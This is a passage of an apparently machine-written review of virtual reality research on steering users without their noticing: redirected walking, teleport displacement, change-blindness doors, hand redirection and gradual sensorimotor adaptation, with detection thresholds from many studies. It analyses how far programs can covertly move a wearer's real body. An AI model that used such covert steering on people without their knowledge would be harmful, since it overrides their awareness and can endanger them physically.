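The program also flickered small patches at the edge of the view to provoke extra saccades. This did not help the first group, whose average hidden turn was 149 degrees with flicker and 164 without. In the second study, flickering both the patches and the target objects produced 167 degrees, significantly more than flickering either alone, but no one in that study did the task without flicker. So these results do not show that a program can increase the number of usable eye movements at will.

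### A busy player in a small room

Joshi and Poullis (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness for Redirected Walking Using Dynamic Foveated Rendering*, tried to hide larger turns by keeping people occupied. Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain sight because one's attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, many viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the players.

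Their program tracked the eyes and did not rotate a region 60 degrees wide around the point of gaze. It rotated everything outside that region by up to 13.5 degrees, drew it at lower resolution, and blended a ring between the two to hide the join. When the person blinked or looked elsewhere, the program could also redraw the centre at the new angle.

Eleven people stood and looked for virtual pumpkins for a minute. During the second half, the scene rotated steadily at 6 degrees per second. Still wearing the headset, they then tried to face their original direction and were wrong by 171 degrees on average. All of them said they had not perceived the rotation, although six had taken part in an earlier experiment that asked them to report visual distortions. In a later test, 25 people played a game in which they shot aliens and walked at least 42 virtual metres within a real space of 4 by 4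 metres. The program turned the scene 1.73 times per second by an average of 3.15 degrees, or about 5.4 degrees per second counting left and right turns alike. None of the players reported any manipulation.

Both results are far above what blinks or saccades alone allowed, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to attention. Every participant had a task, so there was no comparison group without one. The pumpkin hunters were also turning on the spot, which probably masked some of the rotation. The players knew to expect resets at the edge of the space, so they could have attributed any disorientation to those.

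Undetected rotation may normally cause people to lose track of the real room. Suma, Krum and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Redirection on Spatial Orientation in Real and Virtual Environments*, asked people to point at real and virtual targets and found that rotation changed their sense of direction in both worlds. Someone who tried to leave the room with the headset on could walk confidently toward the wrong wall.

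### Whether distraction reliably widens the range

Comparing the same people with and without a distraction gives better evidence on attention. In *Look at That Distractor*, Zou, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for translation gain, which stretches or shrinks the distance walked. They first tested perceptual load, which is how much of a person's attention a task takes up. When the main task was hard, 4 of 14 people noticed a new object in the scene, compared with 10 of 14 when it was easy. They used an easy task in the main experiment so that participants would notice the distractors.

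The 26 participants, all graduate students, escorted a virtual cat along an 8-metre route. In one condition, a person or a dog came out from behind a house and the participant had to scare it off by looking at it. While they looked, the program changed the gain from 1 to a value between 0.5 and 1.5. Participants then said whether their virtual movement had been greater or smaller than their real one. The range of gains they could not reliably detect was twice as wide with distractors (0.84 to 1.32) as without them (0.91 to 1.15).

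This is a clear difference, but the altered gain was designed to last only about half a second. At a gain of 1.32, someone walking at 1 metre per second would cover less than 18 extra centimetres each time. The range is therefore not comparable with Steinicke's 0.86 to 1.26, for which the gain applied to the whole walk. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a constant-gain condition and that they did not randomise when the gain changed.

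Besides occupying people's attention, the distractors made them turn their heads to the side as they walked. Some participants said they noticed speed changes most clearly when looking straight ahead, and one described the scene speeding up at the edges of their vision. A distraction that kept people looking forward might therefore hide speed changes less well.

Other results are mixed. Nguyen's participants missed stronger curves while counting down in sevens, and Zou and colleagues cite several studies in which distractors helped to hide rotation gain. They also cite a 2023 thesis by Ringsby, who measured thresholds for all three main gains with a distractor present and found no significant effect on the threshold for translation gain. Coles and colleagues list distractors as a way to exceed the standard thresholds, and designers do use them for that. Attention to another task sometimes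 widens the undetected range, but the effect depends on the type of gain and probably on where the task makes people look, so a program could not assume that a busy wearer would miss more.

### Moving the landing point of a teleport

Many virtual reality applications let people move by teleporting. The user points a controller at a spot on the virtual floor, presses a button and is there at once. Because the user expects the view to jump, a program can put them down slightly away from the chosen spot.

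Connolly, Zordan and McDonnell (2026), in *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting*, measured how far people can be displaced from their chosen landing spot without noticing. Thirty-one participants teleported around a virtual art gallery in jumps of about 2.5 or 9 metres. After each jump they were asked, "Do you feel you landed in the spot you selected?" A staircase procedure set the size of each displacement. The experimenters excluded one other participant, who gave too many wrong answers on unaltered jumps.

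| Length of jump | Threshold when landing too far forward | Threshold when landing too far back |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 metres | 0.75 metres | 1.33 metres |
| About 9 metres | 0.98 metres | 1.64 metres |

These distances are much greater than the 9 centimetres that a blink could hide. On short jumps, the program could land people more than halfway back to their starting point without their noticing. Longer jumps could hide proportionally smaller shifts, up to 11 percent of the jump's length forwards and 18 percent backwards.

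The thresholds are the points where people noticed half the time, which is about as strict as 75 percent correct in a forced choice. But the answers also depend on how readily people blame the program, rather than their own aim, for a bad landing. Connolly and colleagues consider their figures conservative because participants were concentrating on where they landed.

Most participants who described their method said they used walls or objects as landmarks. This may explain why they were worse at detecting backward shifts. Someone who lands too far back still sees everything they expected to, whereas landing too far forward may put them past the chair they were aiming for. People with more experience of virtual reality were better at detecting backward shifts after short jumps, and people who were good at imagining other viewpoints were better at detecting them after long jumps. Thresholds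 might differ in an open landscape with few landmarks.

Displacing a person's landing point during teleportation changes where they stand in the virtual world, what they see first and how close they are to others. It does not steer their body across the real floor, because teleportation moves only the viewpoint. Connolly and colleagues propose using such displacements to keep people at a comfortable distance from one another, help beginners navigate and guide players toward objectives.

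### Doors that move behind the wearer's back

A program can also steer people by rearranging the scene without changing how their real motion is displayed. This exploits change blindness, the failure to notice even large changes that happen while vision is interrupted. Langbehn cites an experiment in which people did not notice when someone else replaced the person they were talking to. In a headset, looking the other way can be enough of an interruption.

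Suma, Clark and colleagues, in *Leveraging Change Blindness for Redirection in Virtual Environments*, built a virtual office with 12 rooms, corridors 18 metres long and about 218 square metres of floor. People explored it without leaving a physical area of 4.3 by 4.3 metres, about a twelfth of the office's size.

The trick worked the same way in every room. The visitor came in from the corridor and walked to a desk to switch on a computer screen. As they approached it, the program moved the door behind them to the adjoining wall and rotated the corridor outside by 90 degrees. The visitor left through the moved door and continued down what seemed to be the same corridor, but in a different physical direction. While they were in the corridor, the program added a door to the next room and replaced the furniture behind it. When they went in, it removed the old door. By the end of each virtual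 corridor, they had walked once around the edge of the real square.

Across two studies, only one of 77 participants definitely noticed that the scene had changed, although a full tour included 12 such changes. The questionnaire in the first study, which had 37 participants, mixed the real manipulation with invented ones, such as flickering or changes in brightness, and asked people to rate how obvious each had been. It then told them that certain objects had changed location in every room and asked which ones. According to *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality* (2015), a hint or repeated viewing can make people see a change they have missed. In the first study, the hint came after the headset was off, so people could check only their memories.

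Some participants in that study had to memorise pictures on the screens, in case the illusion depended on distraction. So few people noticed the change that the task can have made little difference to whether anyone caught it outright. Participants had seen the size of the laboratory beforehand, so they could have worked out that an 18-metre corridor would not fit inside it. They could still draw coherent maps of the office and point to places in it.

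The twelve rooms overlapped, because the program used the same piece of real floor for all of them and displayed only the one the visitor was in. Researchers call layouts that could not exist in reality "impossible spaces", and Connolly and colleagues report that people readily accept them. Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2022), in *Redirected Walking in Infinite Virtual Indoor Environment Using Change-blindness*, extended the idea to an unlimited number of rooms. Their program moves and resizes the current room by shifting walls the wearer is not looking at, so the room always fits inside the available floor. They also measured a detection threshold for these wall movements, which shows that wearers can notice them too.

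Unlike curvature gain, moving the doors worked only if people visited the office's rooms in order. Anyone who skipped a room and kept walking would have reached the edge of the tracked area before the corridor ended. A program that generated or altered the scene as people explored could adapt the layout to their choices, but in this study the designers had fixed the sequence and the participants followed it.

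### Steering by things that people can see

The virtual office kept the mapping between real and displayed motion one-to-one throughout. Suma and colleagues describe the reversal this way: "we manipulate the environment to generate the motions we want the user to take". The wearer has no gain to detect, and software that compares tracked motion with displayed motion would find no mismatch. To notice the change, people would have to remember which wall the door had been on.

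The computer screens lit up in plain view as participants approached, and switching them on was the task. The screens also kept participants facing away from the door while it moved. Every participant saw the screens, but seeing them did not reveal this second purpose, so hiding it required no lapse of memory. A threshold experiment can measure whether someone perceives a change in the scene, but not whether they know why an object is there.

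The same is true of the dog and the stranger who threatened the cat. Participants had to watch them, and the program changed the gain while they did. Participants also rated the environment as more realistic and more involving when these distractors were present. People can therefore enjoy an element that helps to steer them and choose to keep it, which gives them little reason to question it.

Several of these researchers suggest using their methods to influence where people look or go in the virtual world. Langbehn proposes turning the camera slightly during a blink to draw a viewer's attention to something important in a story. Sun, Patney and colleagues suggest leading museum visitors along a planned path. The experiments did not test these proposals.

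There is some evidence that guidance changes what people find even when they notice it. Connolly and colleagues describe an experiment by Caserman and colleagues (2019) in which teleporting also turned users toward points of interest. Users noticed the turning and were more likely to discover hidden or overlooked objects than people who teleported normally. A designer could get a similar effect by laying out a path so that people face a particular object as they arrive. Everything in the scene would be visible, but the wearer could recognise the steering only by knowing what other layouts the program could have shown and why it showed this one.

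## Corrections to reaching and walking that people make without noticing

When a display shows someone's hand or body slightly off course, they usually correct it, and often cannot report afterwards that they did. Psychologists studied these corrections long before VR headsets went on sale. The experiments are relevant to steering because the correction moves the real hand or body somewhere the person did not intend.

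### Prediction, comparison and correction

The usual explanation is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will look and feel like. It then compares the prediction with what the person actually sees and feels. If the hand appears further to the right than predicted, the brain shifts the rest of the movement to the left. According to this model, the brain corrects small errors automatically, while people may perceive larger ones and correct them deliberately (Fasola, Betka and colleagues, 2026, *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*).

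Researchers have likened this process to a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects. The filter calculates a new estimate as prediction + K × (sensed − predicted), where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the senses are more reliable. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is straight ahead, the display shows it 2 centimetres to the right, and K is 0.8. The brain then estimates that the hand is 1.6 centimetres to the right, so the person moves it left to reach a target straight ahead. People can make such corrections without noticing. In one well-known experiment, researchers moved a target while people's eyes were jumping toward it. People didn't notice the move, but their hands went to the new position.

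### Lines drawn under false feedback

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, used a computer to give people false visual feedback about their hand movements, which Nielsen had done by showing people someone else's hand. Participants drew lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the displayed line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees.

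Participants moved their hand the other way, so that the line they saw stayed straight. To cancel a 10-degree tilt over a 20-centimetre line, the hand has to end up about 3.5 centimetres to one side. When asked after each trial which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. In a second session, they closed their eyes and drew a line in the direction they thought their hand had moved. These drawings also showed that they knew little about the real movement.

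Later evidence suggests that Fourneret and Jeannerod went too far in concluding that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people used a joystick to move a cursor to a target. On some trials the program made the cursor deviate, by about 20 degrees on average, and it adjusted the angle so that people noticed roughly two thirds of the deviations. They brought the cursor to the target whether they noticed or not. They also said whether there had been a deviation and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Their average confidence was 3.7 when they missed a deviation and 4.6 when they correctly said there was none. The further the cursor had strayed, the less confident they were that there had been no deviation.

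Participants caught 67 percent of the deviations. A rule based only on the cursor's largest error, with the same rate of false alarms, would have caught 42 percent, so participants probably felt part of the mismatch in the hand. They tended to answer "no" when unsure, which may explain some of the misses. A wearer who reports nothing wrong may therefore still have a slight doubt, which a question about confidence could reveal.

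### Walking with a displaced image of one's own body

Kannape, Barré and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, extended the method to walking. Fourteen adults walked 1.8 metres while a large screen in front of them showed a life-size body copying their movements. They had to steer this body through a virtual target. On about three quarters of the trials, the program turned the displayed body's path left or right by a fixed angle after the participant had walked 30 centimetres. Participants then said whether the movement on the screen matched their own.

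Their answers measure the sense of agency, the feeling that a movement and its visible result are one's own doing. This feeling is not very precise. Rothacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched either their own hand or the experimenter's on a screen. When both hands made the same gesture, people mistook the experimenter's hand for their own about 30 percent of the time.

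| Deviation of the displayed body | Said that it matched their movement | Average correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – |
| 5 degrees | 92% | 3.3 degrees |
| 10 degrees | 74% | 5.2 degrees |
| 15 degrees | 47% | 7.7 degrees |
| 30 degrees | 7% | 14.5 degrees |

At a deviation of 14.7 degrees, people were as likely to accept the display as to reject it. This fits an earlier study by the same group, which found that walkers corrected deviations of up to 15 degrees without noticing. But many people do notice deviations in that range. Participants accepted the display on 96 percent of unaltered trials. If they also accepted it on 96 percent of the altered trials where they noticed nothing, they noticed about 23 percent of the 10-degree deviations and 51 percent of the 15-degree ones.

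They also corrected only about half of each deviation. When the deviation was 15 degrees, they turned by 7.7 degrees, which moved their real bodies about 20 centimetres off the line over the remaining 1.5 metres. Each trial ended at 1.8 metres whether or not the displayed body had reached the middle of the target, so people could finish without correcting fully.

In half of the trials, participants counted down in sevens as they walked. Counting slowed them but did not change how much they corrected. While counting, they accepted significantly more of the 10- and 15-degree deviations, which were already the ones they were least certain about. Counting did not help to hide a 30-degree deviation.

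### Why these angles are not curvature gains

The deviation of 15 degrees over 1.5 metres of altered walking can't be converted to 10 degrees per metre and compared with Rothacher's walking threshold of 6.0, because the two manipulations require different corrections. With a fixed deviation, the displayed body moves along a line at a constant angle to the real path, so the walker can cancel it by changing direction once and then walking straight. Curvature gain keeps rotating the whole scene, so the walker has to keep turning.

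The sideways shift also grows differently. For a walker who corrects fully, the shift after walking a distance s is s × sin(α) under a fixed deviation of angle α, and r(1 − cos(s/r)) under a curvature gain of radius r.

| Distance walked | Fixed deviation of 15 degrees | Curve at Rothacher's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 0.39 metres | 0.12 metres |
| 10 metres | 2.6 metres | 4.8 metres |

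The fixed deviation moves people further than the curve does on a short walk but less far on a long one, so no single factor converts one into the other.

The viewing conditions also differ. Kannape's participants watched their body from outside, on a screen at the end of a real room that they could still see. Seeing the room may have helped them judge their direction. If so, a headset could hide larger deviations, but the experiment did not test this.

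### People notice less when the movement goes well

Fasola and colleagues compared hand and whole-body movements in the same 20 people, who moved a cursor to a target with a joystick or by leaning in a supporting frame. On average, people accepted half the trials when the deviation was 26.8 degrees for the hand and 22.0 degrees for leaning. Both are well above the 6.5 to 15 degrees that the paper gives for earlier studies. People who were good at noticing altered hand movements also tended to be good at noticing altered leaning, which suggests that the brain monitors both in a similar way.

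Participants missed more deviations when correcting them meant moving back toward the middle, which was easy, than when it meant moving further out to the side. Fasola and colleagues link this to a general bias toward accepting a movement as one's own when it reaches its goal, even if there is a large sensory error along the way. *Examining Effects of Technique Awareness on the Detection of Remapped Hands*, by Benda, Rheault and colleagues, cites a similar result from a headset experiment by Debarba and colleagues, in which people were less likely to detect an altered hand if the alteration made their task easier. A program that helps wearers reach their targets could therefore probably alter their movements more without being noticed than one that hinders them.

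False feedback doesn't always make people suspicious, even when it hinders them. Fasola and colleagues mention an experiment by White and Diedrichsen in which participants were unaware of the false feedback and blamed their poor performance on a lack of ability, much as Nielsen's participants had done.

A second task made the deviations harder for Kannape's walkers to notice, but Fasola's participants corrected more accurately and rejected slightly more of the altered trials when they also had to name colours. The colours appeared on the target, so the task may have kept participants' eyes where the error was easiest to see.

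### How a headset displaces the hand

Virtual reality developers shift the displayed hand mainly to provide a sense of touch. One real block can stand in for several virtual ones if the program guides the wearer's hand to it each time, a technique called haptic retargeting. Liao, Zhou and Popescu, in *The Effect of Realism on Hand Redirection in Immersive Environments*, describe a common method. The program calculates what fraction of the distance to the real target the hand has covered, and applies the same fraction of the total offset. If the virtual block is 6 centimetres from the real one, the displayed hand is 3 centimetres from the real hand halfway there. The wearer sees the hand drifting away from the virtual block, corrects it, and touches the real block.

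Zenner and Krüger (2019), in *Estimating Detection Thresholds for Desktop-Scale Hand Redirection in Virtual Reality*, tested a simpler version. Their program measured the real hand's direction and distance from a starting point, added a fixed angle to the direction, and drew the hand there, as Kannape's program did with the walking body. To alter speed instead, Zenner and Krüger's program multiplied the distance by a gain. Twelve people reached for a sphere 30 or 40 centimetres away, then said which way the displayed hand had shifted or whether it had moved faster or slower than their own. They knew how the method worked and had seen the largest shifts in advance.

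People could not reliably detect a turn of about 4.5 degrees in the displayed hand's path in any of four directions, which displaces the displayed hand by 3.1 centimetres at the end of a 40-centimetre reach. They also did not reliably notice when the displayed hand moved between 0.88 and 1.07 times as far as the real one, so the real hand could reach about 14 percent further than the displayed hand or 6 percent less far. Distraction made little difference. The undetected range for sideways turns was 8.2 degrees wide without distraction, 7.9 with a virtual bee buzzing and vibrating around the person's head, and 10.1 when people had to read numbers aloud.

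Other experiments found much wider ranges. Benda, Esmaeili and Ragan (2020) shifted the displayed hand by a constant distance and found significant differences between directions. The table below adds their figures and those of Esmaeili and colleagues for altered speed, both taken from a later compilation by Benda and colleagues.

| Change to the displayed hand | Direction | Undetected range |
|---|---|---|
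| Angle (Zenner and Krüger) | Left, right, up or down | About 4.5 degrees each way |
| Speed (Zenner and Krüger) | Away from the starting point | 0.88 to 1.07 |
| Speed (Esmaeili and colleagues) | Sideways | 0.81 to 1.31 |
| Speed (Esmaeili and colleagues) | Up and down | 0.87 to 1.52 |
| Speed (Esmaeili and colleagues) | Forwards and backwards | 0.78 to 1.38 |
| Constant offset (Benda, Esmaeili and Ragan) | Left / right | 10.3 cm / 9.4 cm |
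| Constant offset (Benda, Esmaeili and Ragan) | Down / up | 13.4 cm / 12.8 cm |
| Constant offset (Benda, Esmaeili and Ragan) | Nearer / further | 7.8 cm / 13.3 cm |

A constant offset may be harder to detect than an added angle because the displayed hand still moves in the right direction at the right speed. Only its position is wrong, and people judge the position of an unseen hand poorly. An added angle also makes the displayed hand move in the wrong direction, which the brain can compare with the direction it predicted.

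People can miss much larger changes when they are touching something. Zenner and Krüger cite an experiment by Abtahi and Follmer in which people slid a finger along a real edge and missed sideways changes of up to about 49.5 degrees. Feeling an edge exactly where they saw one probably convinced them that the display was accurate. Zenner and Krüger also cite a figure of 40 degrees from Cheng and colleagues, but that is how much people would tolerate, and they may well have noticed changes that large.

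In *Modeling the Impact of Visual Stimuli on Redirection Noticeability with Gaze Behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the elbow angle of a virtual arm while 16 people moved their own arms. People noticed the change significantly less often when other things in the scene drew their attention. They also had to report on those things, so the extra work may explain part of the effect. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict from eye movements how likely a person was to notice. For new people and new visual effects, its predictions were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, which is accurate enough for a program to estimate roughly when it could displace an arm further.

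The threshold for noticing a correction may change after it is measured. In *Investigating Noticeable Hand Redirection in Virtual Reality using Physiological and Interaction Data*, Feick, Regitz and colleagues (2023) found that people quickly got used to large displacements. They concluded that no absolute threshold exists, and that what people notice depends mainly on their most recent experience of reaching.

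### Whether a convincing body hides the change

Evidence is mixed on whether a realistic virtual hand makes people trust the display more. Liao and colleagues report that Ogawa and colleagues found detection thresholds 31.3 percent higher with realistic hands than with abstract ones, while Hartfill and colleagues found that the choice of hand model made little difference. In *The Impact of Avatar Completeness on Embodiment* (Feick, Zenner and colleagues, 2024), people given more complete virtual bodies felt more strongly that the body was theirs, but their ability to detect a displaced hand did not change enough to matter in practice.

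Liao and colleagues showed people a live video image of their own hand, moved to the wrong place. The 30 participants were no better at detecting this than at detecting a displaced computer-generated hand, even with their real surroundings in view. The video hand was flat and lagged slightly more, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that mixed reality headsets, which show the real room through cameras, would not protect wearers from altered reaching.

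The sense of agency offers little protection against these corrections either. Zenner and Krüger's participants knew about the displacement and were looking for it, yet on average they gave 4.9 out of 7 to the statement that they had full control over the virtual hand at all times.

### Altering a movement and altering a goal

Most of these experiments do not show that the program controlled what people did, even though people corrected their movements without noticing. As in redirected walking, people already had a goal, such as drawing a straight line, and they made the corrections to reach it. Someone who didn't care where the line went would have had no reason to correct it, and the program would have changed only what they saw.

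A program that displaces a person's virtual hand can control where their real hand goes without controlling what they are trying to do. Someone who reaches for a virtual button and presses it has done what they meant to do, but the displacement may have left their real hand 3 centimetres from where they think it is. This is harmless on an empty table but may not be next to a hot soldering iron. In haptic retargeting, the person chooses to pick up a virtual block, and the program determines which real block they touch.

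In some experiments, people fail to do what they intended and don't realise it. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants had to draw straight lines while their virtual body drew ellipses, and their lines bulged into ellipses. They noticed that the display was wrong, and even felt as if they were drawing ellipses, but afterwards they said they had drawn lines as instructed. *Effect of unilaterally manipulating the step length of an embodied avatar* reviews several experiments in which people moved toward the position of an altered virtual body, generally without being aware of it.

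These people followed the displayed limb, whereas Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants moved against it. A likely reason is that when a target is visible, the brain corrects the error between the displayed hand and the target. Without a target, the main error is between the limb people see and the limb they feel, and they can reduce it by copying the display. Copying is a more serious form of control because it can spoil the person's intended action. Even so, the participants who drew ellipses had not changed their minds about what to draw.

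Altered movement might also affect what people want to do, by changing how hard or rewarding an activity feels. Butaslac, Deja and colleagues (2026), in *Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR*, propose using this for exercise. In their prototype, a seated person stretches forward while the virtual hand moves ahead of the real one, so they reach the target sooner. Butaslac and colleagues hope that repeated small successes will make stretching feel manageable and make people more willing to continue, but they have not yet tested this. They cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which a similar mismatch increased rehabilitation patients' motivation and effort, and largely went unnoticed. Those patients already had a reason to exercise, so the result is stronger evidence that altered movement can strengthen an existing goal than that it can create a new one.

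Butaslac and colleagues recognise that such help could make people dependent on it or undermine their trust. They suggest showing people their real progress between sessions and gradually removing the displacement. People deciding whether to continue would then know how far they can really reach.

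## Whether gradual adaptation lets steering grow

People correct an altered reach or walk as they move. If the display keeps showing the same mismatch, they also gradually start to correct for it in advance, which is called sensorimotor adaptation. Part of this adaptation is implicit, meaning it happens without intention or awareness.

If the wearer adapts to an altered mapping between their movements and what the headset shows, a steering program may be able to alter it further without the wearer noticing. The wearer may also keep moving in the altered way after the program stops, which is called an aftereffect. Most of the evidence comes from people reaching for targets on a tablet or walking on a treadmill. Only two of the experiments described here, both from the University of Münster, trained people by bending their path while they wore a headset.

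### Learning from errors

Researchers usually describe adaptation with a short equation, which Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, use in this form:

x(n+1) = a x(n) + b e(n)

Here x(n) is how far the person has adapted by movement n, and e(n) is the remaining error, the mismatch minus the adaptation so far. The retention factor a is the share of the adaptation that carries over from one movement to the next. The error sensitivity b is the share of each error that the person learns to correct.

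Suppose a person keeps 98% of their adaptation from one movement to the next (a = 0.98) and corrects for a tenth of each error (b = 0.1). If a cursor always moves 30 degrees to one side of the hand that controls it, the first error is 30 degrees and the person learns 3 degrees of correction. On the next movement, they keep 2.94 of those degrees and add a tenth of the remaining 27, which makes 5.64. Adaptation, x, stops growing at 25 degrees, where forgetting, 0.02x, cancels learning, 0.1(30 − x), and 5 degrees of error remain. In general, adaptation settles at b/(1 − a + b) times the mismatch, which is five sixths here.

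If a 30-degree mismatch appears all at once, the person sees the full error on the first movement. A program that adds 0.1 degrees per movement takes 300 movements to reach the same mismatch, but the person adapts along the way. The error at any point is then about a sixth of the current mismatch plus 0.7 degrees of lag, so it never exceeds 5.7 degrees. Increasing the mismatch more slowly reduces only the lag, so the error still grows as the mismatch does.

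Small errors are useful for covert steering because people adapt to errors they cannot report. In *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning* (Kim, Darley and colleagues, 2026), 16 people reached for a target while a program rotated the cursor by up to 10 degrees on scattered trials. After a 1-degree rotation, the next reach shifted by about half a degree the other way. When the same people were asked after each reach whether the cursor had been rotated, they could tell reliably only if the rotation was at least about 3.6 degrees. Those who adapted most strongly were no better at detecting rotations.

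In the illustration above, a program that kept every error below 3.6 degrees could build up a mismatch of about 17 degrees by adding 0.1 degrees per movement, or at most 22 degrees by adding less each time. This assumes that people notice the error that remains after they adapt. They might instead notice the gap between where they see their hand and where they feel it, which keeps growing unless their perception adapts along with their movements.

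### Gradual and sudden changes in reaching

*Adapting to visuomotor rotations in stepped increments increases implicit motor learning* (Modchalingam, Ciccone and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of introducing a 60-degree rotation. The 105 participants moved a pen on a tablet, without seeing their hand, to steer a cursor to a target 10 centimetres away. One group experienced the full rotation at once, another had it increase smoothly over 60 reaches, and a third had it increase in four steps, with up to 66 reaches at each step. The experimenters then hid the cursor and told participants not to use any strategy they had worked out. They counted any correction that remained as implicit.

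| How the rotation began | People | Final correction with the cursor visible | Implicit aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 35 | 53.0 degrees | 12.0 degrees |
| Smooth rise over 60 reaches | 33 | 50.3 degrees | 11.2 degrees |
| Four steps | 37 | 51.8 degrees | 22.0 degrees |

Gradual change nearly doubled implicit adaptation, but only when people had time to settle at each level. The smooth rise may have been too fast. At 1 degree per reach, the illustrative model gives an error of about 17 degrees by the end. Modchalingam and colleagues cite an experiment by Butcher and colleagues in which the rotation rose over 320 reaches, and implicit learning was about as high as in Modchalingam's stepped group. However, those participants practised far longer than the group that experienced the rotation suddenly.

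The stepped result doesn't show that people missed the change. Each step was about 15 degrees, four times what Kim's participants could report, and the experimenters had warned everyone that the cursor might behave differently. More than half of the stepped group's correction disappeared when its members could not see the cursor and tried not to use a strategy.

Werner, Strüder and Donchin (2019), in *Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness*, used smaller steps and measured awareness. Their 48 participants adapted to a rotation of 30 or 75 degrees, which began suddenly or rose by 3 degrees per 35-second block. The experimenters measured awareness as the difference between how participants moved when asked to use what they had learned and when asked not to use it. Awareness was high only in the group that met 75 degrees suddenly. The group that reached 75 degrees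 gradually had learned to correct about 52 degrees by the end of training, but was much less able than the sudden group to switch the correction on and off.

This is better evidence that slow change escapes notice, though it measures whether people understood the change well enough to control their response. Someone can sense that a cursor is behaving oddly without being able to control their response to it. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* reports a more recent experiment, in which a rotation increased by half a degree per trial to 70 degrees. The researchers expected participants to become aware of the rotation at some point, and used the gradual increase only to make a precise strategy difficult.

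### The ceiling of implicit adaptation

Implicit adaptation levels off as the mismatch grows, although the simple model predicts that a larger mismatch always produces more of it. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* describes an experiment in which implicit adaptation was the same for every rotation from 15 to 90 degrees, while conscious aiming increased to make up the rest.

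The clearest evidence comes from a method called clamped feedback, in which the cursor always moves at a fixed angle to the target, wherever the hand goes. Participants know this and try to ignore the cursor, but their hands still drift in the opposite direction. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation is preserved in Parkinson's disease* gives the usual final drift as 15 to 25 degrees.

A clamped error never shrinks, so the simple model predicts a final drift of b/(1 − a) times the error. With the illustrative values, that is 15 degrees for a 3-degree clamp and an unrealistic 150 degrees for a 30-degree clamp. But Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, found that people's final drift was similar over a wide range of error sizes. Their corrections grew with the error only below 6 degrees. The error sensitivity b must therefore fall as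 errors get larger, which is another reason to keep errors small.

Longer practice does not seem to raise the limit. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that implicit learning remained limited in most participants after five days. There is at least one exception. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, 21 people pushed in a chosen direction without moving their hand, and their average drift under clamped feedback reached 40.8 degrees.

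Whether a steering program could exceed the usual limit on implicit learning depends on what causes that limit. Albert and colleagues argue that implicit learning competes with conscious strategy because both respond to the same error. They reanalysed an experiment in which implicit learning was about 10 degrees whether the rotation was 20, 40 or 60 degrees. People's strategies had grown by 95 percent of each increase in rotation, so the error left to drive implicit learning hardly grew. In a group whose rotation rose in steps, strategies grew by only 55 percent of each increase, and implicit learning rose with the rotation. If this account is right, someone who suspects nothing and forms no strategy could adapt further than most laboratory participants do.

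This explanation has two problems. People under clamped feedback are not using a strategy to cancel the error, yet their drift levels off. Modchalingam and colleagues also found no clear sign that their stepped group relied less on strategy than the other groups did. The stepped groups in the two papers should probably not count as separate evidence. Both had 37 people and the same final rotation, and the papers share three authors, so they may well describe the same participants.

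Zhang, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Perceptual prediction error supports implicit process in motor learning*, propose instead that people learn from the difference between where they meant to move their hand and where they perceive it went. With a large rotation, people look toward the place they are aiming at, so they see the cursor only out of the corner of their eye and give it less weight. A larger rotation therefore does not pull the perceived hand position any further. In their experiment with 60 people, implicit learning was significantly lower for a 90-degree rotation than for 15 or 30 degrees, as this account predicts. The theory's implications are unclear for redirected walking, where the program turns the whole scene and the wearer cannot look away from the altered part.

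Even a ceiling of 15 to 25 degrees leaves room for altered reaching to grow, because it is several times the 4.5 degrees that Zenner and Krüger's participants failed to detect. But the adaptation experiments measured how far the hand adapted, not whether people's detection thresholds rose with it.

### Walking a constant curve in a headset

Bölling, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Shrinking Circles*, measured thresholds before and after people adapted to redirected walking. On the first day, 12 people walked 6 metres at a time through a virtual desert while the program bent their real path by different amounts. After each walk they said whether it had curved left or right. On the second day they walked back and forth between two targets 150 times in about 20 minutes. The path always curved to the right with a radius of 9.6 metres, or 6 degrees per metre. The experimenters then repeated the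 threshold test. On the third day they tested everyone before and after another 150 walks.

The training curve was more than twice as strong as Steinicke's threshold, although the paper describes it as a rounded version of that value. It was still gentler than the curve at which these participants could reliably tell they were walking to the right. Two participants' answers were reversed, apparently because they had confused left and right, so the study's thresholds are based on the other ten.

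| When tested | Curve that felt straight | Threshold for rightward curves | Threshold for leftward curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97 m (0.6 degrees per metre) | 7.7 m (7.4) | 11 m (5.2) |
| After the first training | 12 m (4.8) | 5.4 m (10.6) | 22 m (2.6) |
| Next day | 270 m (0.2) | 5.5 m (10.4) | 12 m (4.8) |
| After the second training | 14 m (4.1) | 5.9 m (9.7) | 36 m (1.6) |

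The first training raised the detection threshold for rightward curves by about 40 percent. For someone walking 3 metres, the undetected sideways shift would grow from about 58 to 81 centimetres, and over 5 metres, from 1.6 to 2.2 metres.

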